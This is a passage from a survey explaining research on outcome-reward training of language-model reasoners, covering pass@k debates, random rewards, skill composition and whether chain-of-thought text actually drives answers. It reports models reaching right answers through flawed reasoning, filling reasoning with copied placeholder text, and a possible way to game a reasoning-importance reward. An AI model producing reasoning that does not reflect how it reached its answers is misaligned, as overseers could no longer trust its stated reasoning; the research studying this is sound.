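The supervised examples matter for interpreting R1's reasoning. DeepSeek's editors preferred a first-person style, and the paper warns that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". R1 also thinks for fewer than 100 tokens on 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems. Reward may have taught it some of this adjustment, but DeepSeek deliberately included brief solutions to questions like 1 + 1 in the supervised examples. The variation in thinking length among competition problems is better evidence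 that R1 learned when to stop.

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models, without any reinforcement learning. For a smaller model, copying a strong reasoner in this way worked better than learning from reward alone. The 32-billion-parameter version trained on the examples solved 72.6 percent of AIME 2024, while a base model of the same size trained with large-scale reinforcement learning solved 47.0 percent.

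### Thinking in chunks

Doubling R1-Zero's length limit changed how much it reasoned, and researchers can also change what a model keeps in memory as it reasons. A transformer normally compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so reasoning ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, redesigned the decision process instead of the network. In their method, Delethink, the model writes a chunk of up to about 8,000 tokens. The system then deletes everything except the question, the first hundred tokens of the working and the last 4,000, and the model continues from there. With up to five chunks, the model can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens without having much more than 8,000 in its context at once. It gets a reward of 1 for a right answer within this limit and 0 otherwise.

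In a thought MDP, this amounts to a new transition rule for thought states. Rewards can therefore train a model to restate important results before the older text disappears.

They used Delethink to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared it with a copy that could see all its reasoning. Both could write up to 24,000 tokens. The Delethink model scored higher on three mathematics competitions and about the same on science and programming questions. When they raised the limit after training, only the Delethink model kept improving, up to 128,000 tokens. Delethink was only slightly faster at the original length. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, they estimate that training on a single GPU would take 7 months with Delethink and 27 without it.

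Delethink seems to work because the model could already reason fairly well in chunks. Before any Delethink training, it did almost as well in chunks as it did normally, and so did two much larger models when given 16,000-token chunks. Training therefore began with plenty of successful examples to reinforce. With 2,000-token chunks, the model started out much worse and improved, but never caught up. Crosswords are also difficult under Delethink for models without Delethink training, because the models can lose words they have already filled in.

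Delethink started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions, so it doesn't test reward alone. It does show that a model can think well from a limited set of notes, and that the rules of the decision process affect how long the model can usefully keep thinking.

### What later recipes show

The recipes differ in how much they add to outcome reward.

| Recipe | Supervised solutions before reward training | What earned a reward |
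|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | None | Right answers and format |
| Oat-Zero | None | Right answers |
| R1 | Thousands at first, about 800,000 later | Right answers, format and consistent language, then also predicted human preferences |
| Delethink | About 800,000, through its starting model | Right answers within a length limit |

Oat-Zero, the recipe of Liu and colleagues, comes closest to using outcome reward alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Dr. GRPO for 27 hours on eight GPUs, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7 to 43.3 percent. However, they suspect that the base model's pretraining had included many questions paired with answers, which would mean it started with more relevant training than the table shows.

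The comparison also includes PRIME-Zero, a model of the same size whose training added rewards for individual steps. It averaged 48.0 percent on five mathematics tests, between Oat-Zero at 51.4 and SimpleRL-Zero, another R1-Zero-style model, at 46.6. The scores show that a model of this size can compete without step rewards, but not whether step rewards help, because the models also differ in other ways.

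Outcome-based methods were still in use in late 2026. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

The leading models of late 2026 reason far better than R1-Zero or any other model from early 2025. This improvement is weak evidence about model-free learning, because the models' developers have not published enough about their training. Supervised solutions, step rewards or search could each account for part of the improvement, and outsiders cannot separate their effects from those of outcome reward.

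## Does the reward teach new reasoning or bring out what pretraining left?

The base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected on its answers before any reward training, and it may have had other reasoning skills too. Reward training might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it might only make the model more reliable at finding solutions it already found occasionally. Most evidence from released language models favors the second view. In controlled experiments, however, reward training has also combined steps the starting model already knew into procedures that model almost never produced.

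### Counting tries

The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is right, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers therefore sample n answers, where n is at least k, count the number c that are right, and calculate

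pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain only wrong ones. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right and k is 3. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 56 contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the first formula would give 0.49, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

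The choice of k can reverse a comparison. Suppose a trained model solves half the problems in 80 percent of attempts and never solves the rest, while its base model solves each problem in 5 percent of attempts.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 14 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Base | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.994 |

The trained model is eight times as accurate on a single try, and most users would prefer it. But the base model overtakes it at 14 tries and solves nearly twice as many problems with 100. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of comparison as a test. If training raises the share of problems solved in one try (pass@1) but not the share solved within many tries (pass@k at large k), it has mainly shifted probability among solutions the base model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems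 that the base model never solved in the same large number of tries, training has extended what the model can do.

### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to many models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other researchers had trained with a reward for right answers. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. Each model wrote up to 1,024 answers per problem, and the base models received no worked examples in the prompt.

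The trained models did better with one try per problem (k = 1), but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the competition that DeepSeek used, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The programming results were similar. In one range of about 50 problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had missed.

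Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model sample its good solutions more efficiently but does not extend its reasoning ability beyond the base model's. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate the stronger model's solutions) scored well above its base model at every k.

The overall pattern is convincing, but the claim that base models consistently outperform trained ones at large k is too strong. Six versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained with a different algorithm, scored between 67.0 and 69.7 percent at k = 256 on new competition problems, and the base model scored 69.1. On the easier MATH500 set, all six finished slightly ahead of the base model. The deficit grew with longer training. Over 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the competition problems rose from 10.2 to 28.3 percent, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9.

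Their claim that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models also depends on perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability, on average, to each token of a text. For two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. But because perplexity is averaged per token, a long text can have low perplexity and still be very improbable as a whole. A 1,000-token solution with a perplexity of 1.2 has a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁹, as does any other text of that length and perplexity, right or wrong. The comparison shows that the trained model's answers resemble the base model's, but it doesn't show how often the base model would get a hard problem right.

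### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough tries, a model can also score by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries, and would almost certainly hit it in 8,192. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that jumps to plausible answers could gain a lot from large k without being able to solve the problem.

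Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the solutions to the hardest problems themselves. On AIME, they removed problems that seemed easy to guess, then looked at those the base model got right less than 5 percent of the time. Leaving out one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

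In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) scored models with their measure CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer as correct only if the written reasoning (the chain of thought, or CoT) is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by a variant of GRPO. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each one several times.

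On ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up as before. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result matters more because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much less clear on two easier sets, which the base model could already solve soundly in a few tries. The trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike those in the training data.

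Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers should favor sound reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose 20 percent of a model's solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed ones 10 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.26. Under GRPO, the average advantage is about +1.46 for a sound solution and −0.36 for a flawed one. However, every solution that reaches the right answer gets +1.69, even if its reasoning is flawed. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

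The theorem explains how outcome reward can improve reasoning without checking it. It doesn't show that the reasoning is new, because training can favor sound solutions only if the model already writes some. The stricter AIME scores are a better reply to Yue and colleagues, though they depend on a fairly small judge that may be biased toward the careful style that reward training produces. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgements by hand. Yue and colleagues tested the same pair of 32-billion-parameter models on the 2024 AIME. But the AIME solutions they read by hand came from 7-billion-parameter models, so the two checks of reasoning don't conflict directly.

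### Does longer training help?

Another possible objection is that the models in these studies had not trained long enough. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers argued that longer training on a wider range of tasks can let a model solve problems that the base model fails even after many tries. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. To keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer, they adjusted GRPO's clipping and, as DeepSeek had done, periodically replaced the reference copy.

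*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the resulting models with far more tries, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Four of its researchers had also worked on ProRL. The paper recorded which questions each model solved at least once, which shows gains and losses that would cancel out in an average. These are the counts for the second version of the ProRL model.

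| Questions | Both models solve | Only ProRL solves | Only the base solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects and puzzles | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

The model gained 48 questions and lost 175. Chance affects these counts because a question that a model solves once in n tries on average has only a 63 percent chance of being solved at least once in n samples. If both models had this success rate, luck alone would produce as many gains as losses (about 23 percent of such questions each way). Luck therefore can't easily explain why losses were 3.6 times as common as gains, though it may account for some of the 48 gains.

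The improvement was often large on questions that both models could solve. On hard graph-coloring puzzles, an earlier ProRL model was right on 96 percent of single tries and the base model on 12 percent, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 tries. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of tries tested. On leg-counting puzzles, ProRL scored 28 percent on a single try and the base model 4 percent, but with 1,024 tries the base model scored 40 percent and ProRL 30 percent.

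ProRL's claim therefore has some support outside mathematics, where the base model probably had less practice. But prolonged training didn't prevent the overall loss of coverage. Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, one with reward and one by imitating worked solutions. On Minerva, the reward-trained model led on a single try (41 percent to 36), but the imitation-trained model led at 256 tries (67 percent to 55). Supervised training can add solutions that the model would not have written on its own, which is harder for reward training because it starts from the model's own attempts.

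### Why Qwen improved and Llama stalled

If reward works mainly on what a model already does, the same training should have very different effects on different base models. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

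They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Both started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and improve quickly. It finished at about 60 percent, while Llama reached about 30 percent.

Gandhi and colleagues had another language model look for four habits in the written reasoning:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
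- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target.

Before any reward training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama briefly (priming) on Countdown solutions that displayed them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model. After the same reward training, the primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Extra length alone didn't help, since Llama primed with long strings of meaningless filler stayed at 30 to 35 percent. In a model primed with all four habits, reward training strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two, probably because Countdown rewards trying combinations and checking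 them.

Priming worked just as well when every sample solution ended in a wrong answer. The samples apparently helped by getting Llama to attempt problems in a way that sometimes succeeded, and the reward then selected the attempts that worked. In Hanna and Corrado's terms, priming made useful thoughts more likely to occur by chance. The samples may still have taught some arithmetic or useful combinations, because a solution with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps.

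In a final experiment, the researchers selected ordinary mathematical web documents that showed the habits, had a language model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After reward training, this model performed about as well as Qwen. A second Llama, trained on the same amount of rewritten text with few signs of the habits, improved little. Since the same model rewrote both sets in the same format, this is good evidence that the content of pretraining matters, at least for 3-billion-parameter models playing one game.

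### Rewards given at random

Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that some models became better at mathematics even when the reward had nothing to do with whether their answers were right. The effect appeared mainly in Qwen models, and such rewards often failed with other model families, which suggests that the base model matters.

If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong answers both have an average advantage of zero, so a simple policy-gradient update should change nothing on average. One proposed explanation for the improvement seen with random rewards is GRPO's clipping. With a limit of 20 percent on each increase, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the limit, because 0.9 × 1.2 is more than 1. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches it at 0.024. Beyond that point, random rewards can still push the rare token down but not up, so training may drift towards whatever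 the model already prefers, which helps if the model's preferred way of working is a good one.

The effect makes studies that use only Qwen models harder to interpret, because some of their gains might have appeared with almost any reward. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) lists spurious rewards among several methods that reproduce much of the gain from reward training. But a random reward doesn't indicate which of two unfamiliar methods works, except by luck, so it can't explain how Llama, once primed, learned to play Countdown, or why the model kept some habits and dropped others.

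*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats random-reward training as a way to probe what a model can already do. It also considers the information researchers add when they select one run from many. Someone who trains several models with coin-toss rewards and keeps the one with the best test score has used the right answers to choose it.

Some of the early gain also comes from formatting. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mainly improves how a model formats its answers, while longer training modestly improves its reasoning. It also examines 29 school-level problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reward training, when it always chose its most likely next token, and got right afterward. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 random samples per problem. This was a fairly easy test, since 23.5 percent of the base model's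 individual tries were correct. The result shows how misleading a single answer can be, but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model solves once in 10,000 tries.

### Combining known steps

A model can also do something new by combining steps it already knows. Suppose it knows how to reverse a word and how to double every letter. Reversing a word and then doubling every letter of the result is a new task, even though it contains no new operation. Yuan and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills of this kind, and reported that trained models solved combinations that the base model failed despite many tries.

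This is evidence against the strict view that reward adds nothing. However, the starting model was trained on a huge amount of text, which may have taught it to combine functions in general. The scoring also covered only the final output, so the results give little insight into how the model produced it.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, propose that training can make a problem that looked impossible solvable just by improving the model at steps it could already do, because the success rates of the steps multiply. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. If training raises the success rate per step to 70 percent, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

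Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of symbols. In one, each item is a set of three letters, and combining two items means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again at A after Z. Thus A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps on single combinations only, then tested them on problems with two to five combinations in a row.

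The trained model succeeded on at least one try in eight for 22.6 percent of the problems that a base model had failed in all 128 tries. Its average success rate on these newly solved problems was about 60 percent. Success on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps. However, the Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy on several single steps that they had done well before training, while Qwen lost much less.

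Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many tries the model gets. A model with a success rate of 0.24 percent has a 73 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but only an 8 percent chance of failing 1,024 times. The base model might therefore have been able to solve many of the problems that Wang and colleagues call impossible, but only rarely. This objection matters less in practice for longer problems. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it would need about 170,000 tries on average to succeed once, while a model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time would need about 35. The base model can technically solve such a problem, but too rarely to help anyone who wants the answer.

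### Shortcuts nobody demonstrated

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, went further by controlling all of their model's pretraining data. They invented a set of rules for rewriting strings of letters, such as replacing "dff" with "b", and pretrained a small transformer on long sequences of single replacements. The model then had to shrink a long string to one target letter. It received a reward of 1 if it ended on that letter and wrote its steps in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

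The model could write only 256 tokens. Replacing one piece at a time took more than that on the harder problems, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in one step. The pretraining data never showed such shortcuts as single steps. The reward didn't require the shortcuts to be valid, but the researchers could check each one against the rules.

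| Starting model | 64 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that just fit the limit | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| One step too long | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| Two steps too long | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Three or four steps too long | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After reward training, the model solved problems even in the last group within 16 tries. It first got better at single replacements, then began to use valid shortcuts, and later reused the shortcuts it had found. Many of the training problems fit within the limit, so it had easier problems to learn from, as in the chain and tree proofs.

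The researchers compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but then the improvement stopped and the model produced many more invalid shortcuts than with GRPO. This difference arises because GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose four of eight answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and three failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the shortcut along with the rest of the successful answer. GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the shortcut receives a total of −2 and becomes less common.

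The pretraining data again made a large difference. Models that had seen few consecutive shrinking steps never reliably learned the shortcuts, and adding more shrinking steps that weren't consecutive didn't fix this. The base model therefore needed some practice at doing several shrinking steps in a row, as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which they had taught to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. At four increasing levels of difficulty beyond the token limit, the reward-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 tries. The starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 tries. All of the trained model's successes used a valid shortcut. In seven of nine circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

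This is some of the strongest evidence that reward can create a procedure instead of just selecting a complete solution. But the result depends on the token limit. With enough tokens, the starting model might have solved many of the same problems one step at a time. The experiment shows that the model learned a new, shorter method, but it doesn't show that the starting model couldn't find the answers.

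### When each view holds

Token limits complicate studies of released models too. Yang compared 20 reward-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the tokens run out, answering correctly more reliably when finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight tries.

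With limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82 percent of the change. Given more tokens, the starting models closed most of that gap. For 16 of the trained models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the training limit. These trained models usually improved mainly in reliability. Solving otherwise unsolved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets.

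Yang also examined a sample of 26 steps that separated a trained model's right answer from the starting model's wrong one. The starting model had written every one of these steps somewhere in its other answers. For 17 of them, its wrong answers included the step but failed to carry it through. This looks a lot like the mechanism Wang and colleagues describe, in which training makes known steps more dependable. The results probably understate what reward can add to a plain base model, because the starting models had already learned long reasoning by imitating stronger ones. Eight tries are also few, though when Yang sampled and checked many of the apparent new successes again, very few held up.

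These findings are easier to reconcile if the effect of reward depends on how close the starting model is to a solution. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) classifies problems as already easy, reachable, at the boundary, or out of reach for the base model. It traces the loss of coverage to problems at the boundary, where the base model is unreliable but can succeed with enough tries. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, and training samples eight answers at a time. About 92 percent of those groups will contain no right answer, so the model can rarely learn from this problem. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same weights, which may make the right answer even less likely.

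On harder tasks, knowing the steps may not be enough. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on artificial tasks and found that some could carry out every required step yet learned nothing from reward, because they never produced a complete solution. After they were shown a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, reward improved them substantially. Wang and colleagues' models did not need such examples, even though they trained only on single steps, probably because they had already learned from ordinary text how to carry a result from one step to the next. Reward could then make the steps more accurate without having to teach the models to connect them.

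Reward therefore seems to select and strengthen solutions that the base model already finds at a reasonable rate. It can make long solutions practical when the model knows the steps and how to connect them but usually makes a mistake somewhere. If complete solutions never occur, training also needs easier problems or worked examples. Current base models probably already solve most standard mathematics test problems at a reasonable rate, which would explain why both Yue and colleagues and Yang found so little new reasoning.

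To decide between the two views, researchers need to know what the model saw before reward training. *LittleLearner* (2026) offers a model with deliberately limited pretraining for this purpose, and *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies the stages of training together. A convincing test would give the starting model thousands of tries and plenty of tokens, check its reasoning as well as its answers, and include a random-reward control. If the reward-trained model then regularly solved problems that the starting model never did, selection among existing solutions would be a poor explanation. If the starting model solved them too, even rarely, researchers would still have to decide how rare a solution must be before making it reliable counts as teaching something new.

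## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Rewarding right answers makes a language model's solutions more reliable, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning led to the answer. In Hanna and Corrado's theory, training selects a thought only if the agent does better with it than without it, so text that has no effect on the model's answer isn't thinking. After reward training, small models' answers sometimes don't depend on their written reasoning, mainly on tasks the models can learn to answer directly. But reasoning text can also improve a model's answers when the words are meaningless or wrong.

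### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, introduce two measures. The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), tests whether the model uses its text. They cut the reasoning off after its first k tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability pₖ of the answer it originally gave. They then compare pₖ with p_T, the probability after all T tokens, and average over every cutting point:

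CIR = (1/T) · Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the final answer has a probability of 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 from then on. The divergence is 0.53 bits in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the answer had a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR would be 0.

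CIR is measured on whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, so a high score shows that the text affected the answer but not that it improved it.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the text contains enough information to reach an answer. The researchers delete the final answer from the reasoning and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise. Clear reasoning towards a wrong answer can still score 1.

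### Forty tasks with outcome reward

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. The tasks included geometry, sorting words and rotating matrices, and the model could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model had practically settled on its answers to them before it started to reason.

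Three other small models gave broadly similar results. In one extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to fill the reasoning section for futoshiki, a number puzzle, with the words "reasoning process here", copied from the prompt's description of the format.

The researchers also trained copies of Qwen to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the copies that answered directly scored about 5 points higher on average. On tasks where either measure ended higher, the copies that reasoned scored 18 points higher. So the model mostly didn't use its reasoning on tasks that didn't require it. This is roughly what Hanna and Corrado's theory predicts, except that the useless text didn't disappear, because nothing in the reward discouraged it.

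Harder tasks gave different results. CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63 percent of the tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The decline on easier puzzles is therefore weak evidence about a model that is learning difficult mathematics.

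### Teaching or rewarding useful reasoning

Reasoning could still help on the tasks where the model ignored it. Yu and colleagues chose eight of these tasks and, before the reward training, trained the model on a few worked solutions by a stronger model, o3-mini. They left out the final answers, so the model learned only to imitate the reasoning.

| Worked solutions | CIR after reward training | SR after reward training |
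|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without worked solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of them. Useful ways of reasoning existed, but the model hadn't found them when trained on outcome reward alone. Much depended on what the model could do at the start, as with the Llama models that learned Countdown only after priming.

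The researchers then added CIR or SR to the reward, without using worked solutions. Rewarding either one generally raised both, while accuracy stayed about the same. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but it is weak evidence of better thinking, because the model came to depend more on its text without getting more answers right. A model could also raise its CIR by becoming worse at answering before it reasons.

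SR has a different loophole, since a model could repeat the question in its reasoning. The researchers checked for this by removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer, and SR still improved.

### Dots instead of words

Another limitation of CIR is that cutting the text removes both the steps it describes and the computation the network performs while generating it. A transformer runs once for every token, whatever the token is.

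In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated the effect of written reasoning from the effect of extra computation by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. They trained a small transformer to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero, when each column of digits is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items add up to zero because both columns sum to 10. With 12 items, the network scored 66 percent when it answered immediately, close to guessing, and 100 percent when it had dots before the answer. The network could use the dots to add different pairs at the same time, then look for a third item to match each pair.

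Learning to use the dots was hard. Networks that trained only on dots did no better than those that answered immediately. To benefit from dots, networks also had to train on examples of written reasoning whose steps could run in parallel. Ordinary reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, didn't help. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots.

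Larger models now gain from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Adding dots or a counting sequence raised its accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent. On short systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31 to 61 percent. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help at all.

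Brauer and colleagues could decode intermediate results, such as Mozart's age, from the network's activity at the dots. To test whether the network used this activity, they transplanted it from one question to a second question about a different fact. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer 13 percent of the time. This shows that the hidden results affect behaviour, as the edited plans did in the Sokoban network.

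Dots add parallel computation, but they can't replace writing in tasks that need a long series of dependent steps, such as the cup problem. If the network writes down Mozart's age, the next run can start from that number at its first layer, which it can't do after a dot. For the equations, Brauer and colleagues found that dots spread the model's usual direct computation over more positions, whereas with written reasoning, each intermediate result appeared just before the model wrote it down.

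Reasoning tokens may also be something between empty filler and literal steps. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes them as a way to carry a computation's state from one run of the model to the next. The words could carry information that the model uses, even if that information differs from their meaning in English.

### Search traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested what happens when reasoning has the right form but concerns the wrong problem. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Before each path, the training data included a trace of the squares that the search algorithm A* had examined. A program could check every step of these traces.

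For some models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so the search was unrelated to the maze in the question. They then trained each model further with GRPO. The table gives results on the type of maze used in training.

| Mazes and traces | Correct paths before GRPO | Correct paths after GRPO | Valid traces among correct paths, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1%, 98.2% |
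| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0%, 0% |
| Loops allowed, correct traces | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1%, 43.4% |
| Loops allowed, swapped traces | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0%, 0% |

A model trained on paths without traces solved only 10 percent of the mazes without loops, so traces helped a lot, even when they came from the wrong maze. They most likely worked as filler, giving the network thousands of extra runs to find the path, though the researchers put more weight on the consistency of the traces. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first and recovered as the swapped share approached 100 percent.

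GRPO improved the answers but did not fix the meaningless traces, and in one case it made correct traces less valid. The validity test was strict, since one illegal step made a whole trace invalid. The models had also learned their traces by imitation, so the experiment shows that outcome reward can leave meaningless text in place, but not that outcome reward alone would produce it.

Valmeekam and colleagues also argue that the length of a trace doesn't reflect a problem's difficulty. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper, criticizes work that treats length as effort. The maze evidence is more mixed. On familiar mazes, ranking problems by trace length gave almost the same order as ranking them by the work A* required (a rank correlation of 0.98), but on unfamiliar mazes the relationship disappeared. Length may therefore be a fair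 guide to difficulty only on familiar problems.

### The "Illusion of Thinking"

In a better-known challenge, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

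"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, thinking made little difference or made the results worse. On medium ones it helped, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning got shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

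*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that the original study had scored models as failing instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, that had no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river without any actor being left with a rival agent, and six or more pairs can't do it in a boat that holds three.

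The second objection was that the longer solutions didn't fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 takes 82,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well in a small number of trials.

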